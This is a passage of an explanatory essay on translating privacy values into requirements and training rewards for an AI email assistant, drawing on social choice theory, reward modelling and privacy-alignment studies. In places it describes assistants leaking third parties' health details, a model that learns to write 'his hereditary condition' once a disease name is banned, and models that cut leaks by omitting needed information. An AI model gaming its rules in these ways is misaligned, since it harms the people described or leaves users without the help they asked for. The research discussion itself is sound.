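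A moral theory would help the team choose among the draft rules. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total welfare, would choose C if the scores measure welfare. Someone who gives priority to whoever is worst off would choose B, because its lowest score is 5, compared with 2 for A and 0 for C. Someone who believes that children owe a parent confidentiality would probably choose A unless the father agreed to more. The team would have to state its moral reasons, and other people could then dispute them.

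Someone still has to choose the theory, and a designer who chooses utilitarianism determines the outcome as surely as one who chooses a 25% dam. Friedman and colleagues include theories of duty, consequences and virtue in what they mean by morality, without ranking them. Teams that disagree about moral philosophy, as most presumably do, can therefore use the method. *Design Patterns for the Common Good* allows similar freedom because its method, which is based on virtue ethics, accepts virtues from any tradition.

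Friedman and colleagues also distinguish what people want from what is right. In their 2006 chapter, they warn that facts about the world don't entail values, and they ask whether moral values such as privacy should outweigh or even override non-moral ones such as aesthetic preferences. They leave the answer to each project's conceptual investigation. A project's values can then partly substitute for a theory. UrbanSim's commitment to fairness ruled out a model biased towards drivers, and would have done so even if most residents had wanted one.

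The objection therefore seems right about a team that goes straight from survey scores to a specification. It is weaker against a team that has committed to project values and recorded people's reasons as well as their scores. Such a team could decide, for example, that a risk of losing insurance counts as a strong objection however few people face it. Mid-level principles seem a sensible way to record these commitments, because engineers can agree that exposing the sister to discrimination is wrong without agreeing on why.

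An ethical theory also does not prevent every mistake. *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* (2021), which examines algorithms that assign pupils to schools, cites Manders-Huits's argument that designers may misinterpret stakeholders' values, or that those values may change. It adds that a technology can support a value in theory but fail to uphold it in use, even when everyone agrees that the value matters. For example, a team with a flawless theory of confidentiality could still release an assistant that writes "family medical appointment" on the third Thursday of every month, and the repetition could let the manager guess what was meant to stay confidential.

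### What social choice theory adds

Social choice theory uses mostly mathematics to study rules for combining many people's preferences into one decision. The team can use it to find out which properties a rule has and which combinations of properties no rule can have.

Majority voting gave a clear answer for the hundred people above, but it doesn't always. Suppose three groups of equal size rank the drafts like this:

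| Group | First | Second | Third | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | C | B | A | They want to be open |
| Recipients | B | A | C | They don't want a secret to keep |
| People described | A | C | B | They think a hint invites worse guesses than the truth |

Two of the three groups prefer draft C to draft B, two prefer B to A, and two prefer A to C. Whichever draft the team picks, a majority prefers another. If the team holds two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining draft, the order of the votes determines the result. Starting with A against B leads to C, starting with B against C leads to A, and starting with A against C leads to B.

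The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem goes beyond majority voting. He considered rules that turn individual rankings into a single collective ranking without cycles like this one, and asked for four properties:

- The rule works for any rankings that people might submit.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
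- No one person's strict preferences always prevail.

When there are at least two people and three options, no rule has all four properties. A team therefore can't defend its rule by saying that it meets every reasonable requirement, and has to say which requirement it gave up. The theorem doesn't imply that every rule fails in every case, or that all rules are equally bad.

Scores offer a way around the theorem because they contain more information than rankings. A person who gives A a 9 and C a 0 has indicated how strongly they prefer A to C. But averaging the scores assumes that one person's 9 means the same as another's, which the survey can't confirm. Suppose the team corrects for cautious scorers by stretching everyone's answers so that each person's lowest score becomes 0 and their highest becomes 10. C then has the highest average across the three groups, with 6.7 to B's 6.2, whereas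 B won on the original scores. A statistician could make that adjustment while cleaning the data without realising that it had changed the assistant's behaviour.

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argue that AI developers should use social choice theory when they train systems on the judgements of people who disagree. Developers already combine such judgements when they train a reward model, whether or not they think of this as choosing a voting rule. Conitzer and colleagues ask who should give feedback, in what form, and how developers should combine it.

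One property they discuss is independence of clones, under which adding near-copies of an option shouldn't change which kind of option wins. This matters in practice because a language model can easily produce many versions of the same message. If the hundred people vote for their favourite draft and the team offers five wordings of C, the 80 votes for full disclosure might split into 16 for each wording, and A would win with 20. The team could avoid this by using a voting rule with this property or by grouping similar drafts before the vote.

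Conitzer and colleagues propose a research agenda rather than one rule for every system. Social choice theory can compare voting rules once the design team has settled who votes and on what, but those questions are partly moral and partly political. Separate settings for each person would reduce the need for a common rule when the information concerns only the user. They wouldn't determine whether a user's father should have a veto over a message about his own illness, one vote in a hundred, or no vote because he isn't a customer.

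## Turning privacy values into testable requirements

Suppose the team decides that the father should have some say over messages about his illness. An engineer can't yet test a draft against that decision, because the team hasn't specified which messages and facts it covers or what counts as having a say.

In *Translating Values into Design Requirements*, Ibo van de Poel (2013) proposed a values hierarchy, with values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. The norms spell out what respecting a value involves in a particular setting, and the requirements are things that designers can build and other people can check. In one of van de Poel's examples, housing for laying hens, the value is animal welfare, a norm is that hens should have enough living space, and the matching requirement is a minimum area per hen. The minimum is 750 square centimetres in the larger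 type of cage that EU law still allows.

A farmer could agree that welfare matters and that hens need enough space, and still argue for 600 or 1,000 square centimetres per hen. *Designing for Human Rights in AI* (2020) describes each lower level of the hierarchy as pursued for the sake of the one above it, but not deduced from it. Moving down a level therefore requires adding something, such as evidence about hens, a cost estimate or a moral opinion. Writing out the hierarchy lets other people see where these additions were made.

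A requirement can even undermine the norm it came from. IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, guidance from a European project on farm technology, starts from users' autonomy. One of its norms forbids steering users' decisions, and one of its requirements is to show the pros and cons of each option. But a developer has to choose which pros and cons to show and in what order, and could easily steer the user through those choices.

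### From privacy to a named diagnosis

The team might write this hierarchy for the assistant:

- Value: privacy.
- Norm: do not pass on third parties' health information without their agreement.
- Requirement: withhold named diagnoses from messages to colleagues unless the person described has approved.

Before deriving requirements, the team has to choose a conception of privacy. In *Design for values*, Van de Poel (2024) shows how this choice affects the design of a health app. Designers who understand privacy as secrecy should make the app collect as little data as possible and delete it after a while. If they understand it as control, they need an interface where users choose who sees what, and a database that records the choices. If they understand it as contextual integrity, they have to first establish the norms for sharing health data and then build them into the app.

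The norm about agreement fits the control conception best, although contextual integrity looked like the better working definition for the assistant. Under contextual integrity, the team might have written "pass on a relative's health information only when the recipient needs it and would be expected to hear it". Unlike the norm about agreement, this would let a user tell a manager that a parent is ill. Treating health information more strictly is defensible, but the team should record it as a choice.

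The next step narrows "health information" to "named diagnoses", presumably because an engineer can search a draft for the names of diseases but can't list every remark that hints at one. The two levels then give different answers for some drafts:

| Draft to the manager | Has the father approved? | Meets the requirement? | Respects the norm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My father has Huntington's disease" | No | No | No |
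| "I'm taking my father to the Huntington's clinic" | No | Unclear: the draft names a clinic | No |
| "I'm taking my father to a neurologist" | No | Yes | No |
| "My father has Huntington's disease" | Yes | Yes | Not for the sister, who hasn't agreed to reveal her risk |
| "I have a family medical appointment" | No | Yes | Probably |

The team could close most of these gaps by forbidding any draft that would let a colleague infer a relative's condition. But a person or another model would then have to judge what a colleague could infer, and two judges might disagree. The original requirement is easier to test because it covers less of what the father cares about.

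"Approved" also needs a definition. The assistant could ask the father about each message, store a standing permission, or take the user's word that he agreed. Taking the user's word is the easiest option to build, but also the easiest to abuse. If the assistant stores a standing permission, the father may lose the ability to withdraw it as his disease progresses.

Designers can also build the hierarchy from the bottom up, by taking an existing feature and asking what it is for. Suppose the assistant keeps every draft for 30 days. If the only reason is that old drafts help engineers find bugs, the team has found a setting that affects privacy but that nobody chose with privacy in mind.

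Van de Poel adds that stakeholders may agree on requirements while disagreeing about the values behind them, which the philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus. One person might want the diagnosis withheld because the father should decide who hears it, and another because diagnoses don't belong in an office. Both would accept the requirement, but if the father approved a message mentioning his diagnosis, only the second person would still object. The team should therefore record each person's reasons with the requirement.

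### Four forms of the same requirement

An AI developer can express the requirement in at least four forms:

| Form | How it might treat the father's diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Written principle | "Treat other people's health information as they would wish." |
| Rule | If the recipient is a colleague, the subject is a relative, the information is a diagnosis and the subject has not approved, withhold it. |
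| Labelled examples | The draft naming the disease, marked as a leak, and the "family medical appointment" draft, marked as acceptable |
| Numerical limit | No more than one test draft in 1,000 names a diagnosis without approval. |

A written principle can cover situations that nobody foresaw, including those involving the clinic's name and the sister's risk, but it is less precise. *Privacy Principles*, from the web standards body W3C, notes that people expect different things at work, in a café and at home, so somebody still has to decide what a principle means in each place. In the assistant's case, the model would often make that decision. *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts* (2025) found that language models' decisions about sharing data were oversensitive to variations in the prompt. Two wordings that a lawyer would treat as equivalent could therefore produce different messages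 to the manager.

Li (2026), in *Turning Privacy Risk Assessment Into 20 Questions for Developers*, argues that existing privacy frameworks are too generic for developers who aren't privacy experts. Li accepts that a small change in who asks for data, or why, can reverse a privacy judgement, but thinks that many of these decisions recur and have more structure than they appear to. If so, a team could replace part of a vague principle with a fixed set of questions about each disclosure.

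### Rules, and Privi's help in writing them

Shvartzshnaider, Tong and colleagues (2016) proposed a framework that translates users' privacy expectations into rules over the parameters of contextual integrity. It encodes these rules in Datalog, a logic programming language, so that software can check whether a flow of information is appropriate. Such rules give the same answer every time for the same flow, and anyone who disputes a decision can find the rule that produced it.

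The check works only once its parameters have values. In an email assistant, a language model would have to supply them, for example by classifying "I'll be at the usual Thursday place with Dad" as health information about a relative. If the model classifies the sentence as a social plan instead, the logic will approve the message even though the logic itself is correct.

A rule also fails to account for anything its author left out of the conditions. *CIDER* (2026) tested how well language models predict people's privacy choices and found that models made this mistake when generalising from a person's earlier answers. One model inferred that a participant was comfortable with any message from a trusted contact. It predicted that the participant would accept every version of a message in which a close friend described his own investments, but the participant accepted none. A person writing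 a rule could just as easily make this mistake, for example by writing "my friends may tell me anything" without considering messages about money.

Users may not be able to write good rules unaided. *Not My Agent, Not My Boundary?* (2025) argues that people form privacy boundaries implicitly, in response to particular situations, so it is unrealistic to expect them to write rules that fully capture those boundaries.

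Privi, a tool that Bingcan Guo, Zhiping Zhang and Tianshi Li presented in 2025, addresses this difficulty by helping users write contextual privacy rules and test them in a sandbox that uses a language model. (It is unrelated to Privy, the risk-assessment tool that Lee and colleagues built for product teams.) *CIDER* describes the process as drawing out people's preferences as structured rules through interactive refinement.

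A user of the email assistant might begin with the rule "never mention health to my manager". A test case could then show the assistant refusing to explain a six-week absence for surgery, and the user might add an exception for sick leave. Another case might show the assistant telling a co-worker about the surgery, and the user might extend the rule to everyone at work. The user has now thought about situations that a blank settings page wouldn't have brought to mind.

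The user can correct only the faults that the test cases expose, so the choice of cases matters nearly as much as the rules. If the father doesn't take part, the user will refine the rule about his illness in the sandbox without learning what he thinks of it. A team could invite people in his position to write rules as well, but it would then need a way to settle conflicts between their rules and the user's.

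### Labelled examples and leak limits

Labelled examples are attractive for training because they can capture judgements that people find hard to put into words, but they don't record the reason for each judgement. A labeller may mark the Huntington's draft as a leak because it names the disease, because it mentions the father at all, or because it tells the manager more than the request needs. A model trained on that label could learn any of these reasons. Pairs of drafts that differ in one detail help identify the right one. If the labeller accepts "I'm taking my father to a neurologist" and rejects the same sentence with the disease added, the labeller almost certainly objects to naming the disease.

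It also matters who writes the examples. Lan et al. (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, substantially reduced inappropriate disclosures by training models on only about 700 automatically generated examples, which suggests that a small dataset may be enough. But if the team used generated examples for the assistant, people like the father would need to check them before the team could say they reflected stakeholders' values.

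A numerical limit makes it clear whether the system has passed, if the test is large enough. An assistant that leaks in two drafts out of 1,000 would have about a 14% chance of producing 1,000 test drafts with no leaks. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000, the team would need about 3,000 drafts with no leaks. Even then, if the assistant writes a million messages that touch on relatives' health, a rate of one in 1,000 means 1,000 leaked diagnoses.

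The limit also weights all leaks equally, so mentioning a sprained ankle counts as much as mentioning Huntington's disease. The leak rate depends on which drafts are in the test. A developer could halve it without changing the assistant by doubling the number of drafts, with all the new ones on harmless topics such as lunch.

### Epsilon and the 2020 US census

The best-known numerical limit in privacy research is epsilon (ε), which comes from differential privacy. Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about one person from results computed on many people's data. It adds random noise so that the results would be nearly as likely if one person's record were different. Changing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, where e is about 2.718. At ε = 0.1 the factor is 1.11, so the result reveals hardly anything about any individual. At ε = 5 the factor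 is 148. A smaller ε requires more noise. If a health department publishes the number of people in a town who have Huntington's disease, the standard method makes the count wrong by 10 people on average at ε = 0.1, but by only a fifth of a person at ε = 5.

Officials had to choose such a figure for the 2020 US census. The law requires the Census Bureau to keep individual answers confidential, but states use its counts to draw electoral districts. The Bureau had tried to reconstruct people's records from its published 2010 census tables, and reported that an attacker with commercial data could have correctly identified 52 million people, about 17% of the population. It decided to use differential privacy for 2020.

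The Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee, a group of senior Bureau officials, set the level. A test release in April 2021 used an epsilon of 12.2. Many data users wanted more accuracy, and in June the committee settled on 19.61 for the redistricting data, with 17.14 for data about people and 2.47 for data about housing. An epsilon of 19.61 allows one person's record to change the probability of a result by a factor of up to about 330 million. That is the worst case for all the redistricting tables together, and the loss from a single table is much smaller, but the figure would be hard to present to the public as a strong guarantee.

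Most of the prominent objections concerned accuracy. Alabama sued in March 2021 over the effect on redistricting, and a panel of federal judges refused to block the Bureau's plan. Steven Ruggles, a population researcher at the University of Minnesota, and colleagues argued that the noise would damage social research and that the Bureau had exaggerated the danger, since an attacker could get many of the same matches by chance. Christopher Kenny, Kosuke Imai and colleagues analysed the April release and found that it systematically undercounted racially or politically mixed areas.

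John Abowd, the Bureau's chief scientist, and the economist Ian Schmutte had argued in 2019 that the balance between privacy and accuracy is a social choice, which technical experts can inform but can't derive. Publishing epsilon at least let outsiders see the choice and challenge it in court. But one figure doesn't show who bears the errors. The officials also had to divide the total epsilon between tables and between states, counties and neighbourhoods, and they kept each state's total population exact. For a small town, these decisions may have mattered as much as the total of 19.61.

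Epsilon would cover only part of the assistant's privacy requirement. It could limit what a trained model reveals about any one mailbox in its training data, but the father's diagnosis may be in several mailboxes, and a limit set for one mailbox gives weaker protection to a fact that several contain. Epsilon also wouldn't stop the assistant from naming the disease to the manager, because the assistant reads the father's email while it writes the message, rather than learning it in training. The team would need a separate limit on leaks, and probably one on omissions, since an assistant that never explains anything would meet the limit on leaks.

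### Adapting the method to systems that learn

A farmer can build a cage to a specification of 750 square centimetres, but a team that specifies an assistant's behaviour still has to train the assistant, and training may not produce that behaviour. *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles* (Umbrello and van de Poel, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary tax office that trains a neural network to pick out suspicious returns. To avoid bias, the designers remove ethnicity from the data, and then postal codes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The network might still learn a biased rule from tax officials' past decisions, and inspecting the network may not reveal that rule. Similarly, an assistant trained never to write "Huntington's" could learn to write "his hereditary condition" instead.

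"Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles" proposes three changes to value-sensitive design. Designers should take some of their norms from a set of principles for socially beneficial AI, which includes privacy protection and consent. They should keep monitoring the system after release and redesign it if it develops unwanted behaviour. They should also distinguish values that the system promotes, which they would pursue as far as possible, from values that it must respect, which are constraints that any acceptable design has to meet.

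This distinction is useful for the assistant. Saving the user time is a value to promote, while the father's privacy is one to respect. If the team treated both as scores to maximise, saving enough time could justify leaking his information.

Umbrello and van de Poel proposed a method and didn't train a system. They illustrated the method with Corona Datenspende, a German app that collected data such as heart rate and sleep from volunteers during the COVID-19 pandemic. The app already existed when they applied the method, so the exercise can't show whether following it from the start would have produced a better app.

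An earlier project went further and deployed a working system. In 2018 Haiyi Zhu, Bowen Yu, Aaron Halfaker and Loren Terveen published a method called value-sensitive algorithm design. They used it to build software that recommended new members to WikiProjects, the groups of volunteers who look after Wikipedia's articles on particular subjects. They studied what the volunteers valued before choosing algorithms, asked for feedback on prototypes, and judged the result by its acceptance and its effects on people as well as its accuracy. However, the software drew on people's editing records, and the volunteers' values shaped its design without becoming training data. The project is therefore weak evidence about systems like the assistant, whose developers have to teach it the values through examples and rewards.

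Other researchers have focused on how people express values. In *Enabling Value Sensitive AI Systems through Participatory Design Fictions*, Liao and Muller (2019) asked people to complete unfinished stories, including one in which parents choose the characteristics of a robot nanny. They suggested that such stories could eventually help developers specify rewards, but they tried the idea only with six volunteers and a short workshop, and did not train a system. The format would suit the assistant, since a story could stop just before the assistant writes to the manager, and half the participants could finish it as the father.

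Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Constructing Alignment*, doubt that anyone can specify values fully in advance, because people often recognise a value only when a system's behaviour clashes with it. They asked 12 people who used language models as research assistants to keep a diary of responses that didn't fit the situation. In four workshops of about three hours each, participants worked out which values had been at risk and imagined ways to intervene. They mostly described the model surprising them, failing at the task or misjudging them socially, and rarely described the problems as abstract ethical violations. Their ideas included sliders and maps for adjusting the model, and deliberately not using it.

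This was also a study of what people want. It produced no trained system, and the researchers recruited participants through their own academic networks. The study supports letting the assistant's users correct its behaviour as they go. But the father can't keep a diary of messages he never sees, and he can't protect himself by not using the assistant. If the team left privacy to be worked out in use, users would mostly be the ones deciding it.

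Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, came closer to training by turning individual people's values into reward models. They asked 21 people what "respectful" behaviour meant for a simulated agent picking apples among its neighbours' orchards. Their system showed each person varied examples of the agent's behaviour and asked for a judgement with reasons. It then guessed what the judgements were based on, for example whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, and suggested other things to consider, such as stealing apples or picking up litter. After more questions about uncertain cases, it produced a reward model of that person's idea of respect. Nine other people did the same for ethical decisions by self-driving cars.

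The reward models matched their owners' judgements significantly better than the baseline systems did, and people's definitions varied widely. Developers could use such a model to train an agent, although the two studies tested only the reward models. For the assistant, the team could build one reward model from the user's idea of a respectful message and another from the father's. The two models might score the Huntington's draft quite differently, but the assistant can send only one message.

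## Training a system on pooled privacy judgements

The apple-orchard study built a separate reward model for each person. Developers of chatbots and assistants more often train a single reward model on many people's pooled judgements. That model gives each draft one score for everyone, even when people disagree about mentioning the father's diagnosis.

### From comparisons to a reward

Developers usually collect the judgements as comparisons, in which a labeller reads two drafts of the same message and picks the better one. To turn these choices into scores, they commonly use the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that the chance of a labeller picking one draft over another depends only on the difference between the drafts' scores. If u is a draft's score, the chance P that a labeller prefers the full draft, which names Huntington's disease, to the vague one is:

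P = e^u(full) / (e^u(full) + e^u(vague))

Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances match the labellers' choices as closely as possible. Rearranging the formula gives the gap between the two scores:

u(full) − u(vague) = ln(P / (1 − P))

If the labellers split evenly, the gap is zero. If 80 out of 100 prefer the full draft, the gap is ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. If all 100 prefer it, the gap would grow without limit, so developers can add a small penalty that stops scores from becoming too large.

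The result depends only on how many people prefer each draft, not on how strongly they prefer it. Suppose the 80 people find the full draft slightly warmer and would rate it one point higher out of ten, while the other 20 have the disease in their families and would rate it nine points lower. On average, the full draft is then one point worse than the vague one. If the 20 would rate it only one point lower, the full draft is 0.6 points better on average. The score gap is 1.39 in both cases, so an assistant trained to score well would learn to name the disease in both. Asking another thousand people the same question would give a more precise estimate of the 80% but would not show how much the minority minds.

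### What pooling does to a minority

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects labellers' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as whether a labeller has an ill parent. They proved that, with hidden context, standard training on comparisons ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average chance of winning when labellers compare it with the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a reward model that can give any response any score, so real systems will only approximate the rule. For the hundred people and three drafts discussed earlier, draft C, which names the disease, has the highest Borda count.

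Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of the students who use it come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are US government grants for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grants less, which is slightly more convenient for most students but much worse for the few who can't afford college without a grant.

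Pooling doesn't always go wrong like this. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the scores rank responses by average benefit if people's departures from the average are random and follow the same pattern for every response. Privacy judgements probably don't meet that condition, because people are likely to differ much more over a draft that names a disease than over "I can't come in on Friday". They also showed that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many it has. A team that wants to know how strongly people object therefore has to ask them. But people can exaggerate, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

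The Borda count also lacks independence of clones. In the earlier vote, near-copies of a draft split its support, but under the Borda count a near-copy can help the original win. Suppose 60 of 100 labellers prefer the full draft to a partial one that mentions only a family medical appointment, so the full draft scores higher. The team then adds a clumsy rewording of the partial draft, which everyone ranks just below the original. The full draft wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the other two, for an average of 60%. The original partial draft wins 40% against the full draft and 100% against the rewording, for an average of 70%, so it now scores highest.

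As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to give each response a range of scores instead of one. A wide range can indicate that labellers disagree for reasons the data doesn't record. They tested this on a public dataset in which some labellers had picked the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The reward model's training data didn't show which criterion each labeller had used. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful response 25.1% of the time. A version of the new method that judged each response by the bottom of its range did so 13.4% of the time. Its accuracy at recognising helpful responses was only slightly lower, at 66.2% instead of 68.2%.

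Judging the assistant's drafts by the low end of their ratings would work a bit like a value dam, because a draft that a minority consistently rejected could score badly even if most people liked it. This requires the data to include that minority's judgements.

### 599 people judge an assistant's messages

Until recently, research on training AI agents to respect privacy relied on other AI models to judge what was private. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) uses human judgements instead. Its dataset contains 1,350 pairs of responses and 3,516 annotations by 599 people. Each pair belongs to an invented scenario in which an assistant searches a user's files, messages and memories, then writes something on the user's behalf.

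In one scenario, a healthcare administrator asks the assistant to email a school about an eight-year-old boy's eyesight test. The boy's records also mention that his mother has lost her job, and both drafts told the assistant principal about the family's financial difficulties.

The annotators, recruited through Prolific, read the user's instruction, the two responses and a short story about the situation. They marked whether each response leaked sensitive information or omitted relevant information, chose the better one, and explained why in at least 12 words. They then saw an AI-generated list of what each response contained and could revise their answers. Most pairs had two or three annotators.

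To measure how far the annotators agreed, Tamber and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Annotators agreed about leaks 78.4% of the time and about omissions 75.8% of the time. But kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.56 for leaks and only 0.12 for omissions.

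Tamber and colleagues attribute the low figure mostly to how rare omissions were. Annotators marked only 16.5% of responses as omitting something. Two people who each marked 16.5% of responses at random would agree about 72.4% of the time, mainly on responses that neither had marked. The kappa is therefore (75.8 − 72.4) / (100 − 72.4), or about 0.12.

This explains the number, but annotators still often disagreed about which responses omitted something. The same figures imply that when one annotator marked an omission, a second marked it only about a quarter of the time. For leaks, the second annotator agreed about four times out of five. Annotators disagreed about omissions partly because they couldn't see the files the assistant had searched. They noticed a missing fact mostly when the other response included it, so they could easily overlook a fact missing from both.

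### Two ways to use the annotations

Tamber and colleagues compared two ways of turning the annotations into a reward. The first was a reward model trained on the annotators' preferences and leak labels, which then scored new responses without using any annotations. Annotators could mark a preference as clear or slight, so this model had some information about strength of preference, unlike the basic Bradley-Terry model. Tamber and colleagues did not train it on the omission labels, which they considered too sparse to learn from, or on the written explanations.

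The second was a language model acting as a judge. When it compared two new responses, it read everything the annotators had written about the original pair for that scenario, including their reasons. It had no special training and was told to treat the annotations as guidance, not as the truth.

The researchers used both rewards to train three small models with 4 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They also tried CI-RL, a method Lan and colleagues had used to train models on about 700 generated examples. The table shows percentages of responses to the 200 test scenarios for one of the small models and for the much stronger GPT-5.5.

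| Model | Leaks | Omissions | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B before training | 56.1 | 53.4 | 19.1 |
| Trained with CI-RL | 38.3 | 61.5 | 21.9 |
| Trained with the reward model | 27.8 | 62.4 | 26.1 |
| Trained with the judge that read annotations | 28.6 | 51.2 | 32.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23.3 | 18.3 | 63.2 |
| GPT-5.5 with a privacy prompt | 14.5 | 17.5 | 70.7 |

The trained reward model and the judge reduced leaks by about the same amount, but the reward model did it partly by making the assistant leave out more. The omission rate was about 60% in all three small models trained with the reward model, which isn't surprising because the reward model was trained without omission labels. With the judge, omissions fell slightly in this model, and the share of responses with neither leaks nor omissions rose from 19.1% to 32.6%. The two other small models also did best with the judge.

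Two-thirds of the best small model's responses still had at least one fault. GPT-5.5 did more than twice as well without this training, when given one extra rule against sharing information inappropriate for the recipient. Some of the small models' failures are therefore probably due to limited ability rather than a poor grasp of people's values. Tamber and colleagues had the computing resources to train only small models, so the experiment can't show how much the annotations would help a stronger one.

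The privacy prompt wasn't a reliable remedy either. It reduced leaks by Claude Opus 4.7 from 34.1% to 22.8% of responses but increased omissions from 10.8% to 16.5%. In *LLMs and Contextual Integrity*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes a study that found a worse result, in which models given privacy-conscious prompts ended up "sharing everything or nothing".

### Rewards built from lists

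Lan and colleagues' method doesn't use human judgements in training. GPT-4 writes each scenario, along with a list of strings that the assistant's message should contain and a list that it shouldn't. The reward is:

R = (required strings present / all required strings) − (restricted strings present / all restricted strings)

A response in the wrong format scores −1. The training raised the share of a 7-billion-parameter model's test messages that contained every required string and no restricted one from 29.7% to 48.4%, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), a thesis that includes this work. The rule takes little compute to apply, and anyone can check why a message got its score.

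But it checks only for exact strings. In one of the thesis's examples, Sophia asks the assistant to book a restaurant for a private event, and the restricted medical string is "Diabetes_Management_DrLee". A message telling the restaurant manager "I have diabetes" wouldn't contain this string, so it would lose no points. Sophia might want the kitchen to know, but nobody asked people in her position whether they would.

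Tamber and colleagues found further faults in the lists. In 28 of the 729 examples, the same value is both required and restricted. One hotel booking lists "250 attendees" as allowed under one heading and forbidden under another. About a tenth of the restricted strings are four characters or shorter, such as "john" and "202", and could easily match something harmless. These faults may help explain why CI-RL did worse than the judge in the table. But Tamber and colleagues trained CI-RL on its own examples and tested it on theirs, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the reward from that of the data.

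The formula also determines how much a leak counts relative to an omission. Leaking one restricted string lowers the score by half a point if the scenario has two such strings, but by only a fifth of a point if it has five. The penalty for revealing the father's diagnosis would therefore depend on how many other secrets GPT-4 happened to list.

Developers can change the balance by weighting the two parts of the formula differently. In *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, a model trained with required strings weighted four times as heavily as restricted ones kept out every restricted string in 71.9% of test messages and included every required string in 71.9%. Reversing the weights changed these figures to 82.8% and 68.8%. With only 73 test examples, small differences could be due to chance, but the overall pattern is as expected. The engineers who guessed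 earlier that one leak was as bad as five omissions would use that guess to set these weights.

Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) designed the reward in *PrivAct* so that a model can't make up for even a small privacy leak by being helpful. The reward is positive only if a response leaks nothing, and it then rises with helpfulness. If a response leaks anything, the reward is negative, and a helpful response can score worse than an unhelpful one. This resembles Umbrello and van de Poel's distinction between values to promote and values that a design must respect. In one test, PrivAct leaked in 11.4% of responses and was almost as helpful as a system that checks privacy step by step before answering, which leaked in 23.7%.

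A strict constraint is only as good as its definition of a leak. PrivAct takes its lists of sensitive items from PrivacyLens, a test set whose items were picked out by an older language model. Tamber and colleagues point to a case in that set where a user asks the assistant to send a fertility clinic the details it needs for a consultation, but her available dates and her questions for the doctor are listed as sensitive. An assistant trained on this case would be penalised for doing as she asked. Cheng and colleagues also trained their system with several reward and penalty sizes, which gave different balances of privacy and helpfulness, so a developer still has to choose among them.

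*It Takes Two* (2026) argues that any single reward is too coarse because it doesn't separate completing the task from withholding information. Its method gives a model one set of reasons for including the required facts and another for leaving out the restricted ones, and trains the model towards responses that fit both. The developers again choose how much each set counts. The model generates the reasons itself, to justify decisions GPT-4 has already made. For example, GPT-4 decided that a student writing to a tutoring centre about calculus shouldn't mention getting a C- in the last exam. The model would have to justify leaving out the grade, although a tutor might find it useful.

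### Where the builders' choices enter

Tamber and colleagues' dataset uses much more human judgement than these lists do, but its builders still made many decisions before, during and after annotation. Some of those decisions could affect whose view of privacy the assistant learns.

The researchers had three language models write the scenarios, starting from first names in US baby-name records. The models tended to write about health, so the researchers capped any one subject at 25% of scenarios. They also balanced cases where the sensitive information concerned the user, a third party or several people, which should help the assistant learn about people like the sister. But the models made up the stories as well as the facts, and some of the stories contained remarks that showed annotators what to treat as secret. The story about the eyesight test included a warning that some of the information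 "must not reach school administration". The researchers told annotators on the page to use their own judgement about such remarks, but they would be hard to ignore.

Three language models then filtered the scenarios, and annotators saw a pair of responses only if all three models classified at least one response as a leak. This saved money by concentrating on cases where assistants fail, but it also removed any scenario in which the models did not flag a disclosure that people might have minded. For example, if all three models classified telling a manager about a parent's illness as normal, annotators would not have seen the scenario and could not have disagreed.

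The prompt for the judge that compares responses defines a leak as disclosing "sensitive information that should be kept private from the recipient", which leaves open what should be private and who decides. It defines an omission as leaving out relevant information that is not sensitive, so leaving out a fact that is both sensitive and necessary doesn't count. If the user's company grants leave only for the care of a seriously ill parent, the request will fail unless it mentions that the father is seriously ill. Under these definitions, an assistant that left this out would have made no mistake.

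Annotators had instructions to put privacy first when choosing the better response, and they saw a warning if they preferred the only response they had marked as leaking. They could ignore the warning, but their preferences partly reflect this guidance. The judge had instructions to call a tie if one response was unacceptable because it leaked and the other because it omitted something. The team building the assistant would need to choose between these approaches, preferably after asking the people each kind of mistake would affect.

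An assistant can avoid every leak by writing almost nothing, so Tamber and colleagues penalised any response shorter than half the average length of the two original ones. The penalty rises to 4 points for a nearly empty response, while the judge's scores run only from −2 to 2. Suppose the original drafts to the manager had 60 and 80 words. The minimum would be 35 words, and the message that seemed to satisfy nearly everyone in the stakeholder table, "I need Friday off for a family medical appointment", has nine words and would lose about 3 points. The filtering models always flagged a leak in at least one of the original drafts, so the minimum length may also be partly based on text that should not have been there.

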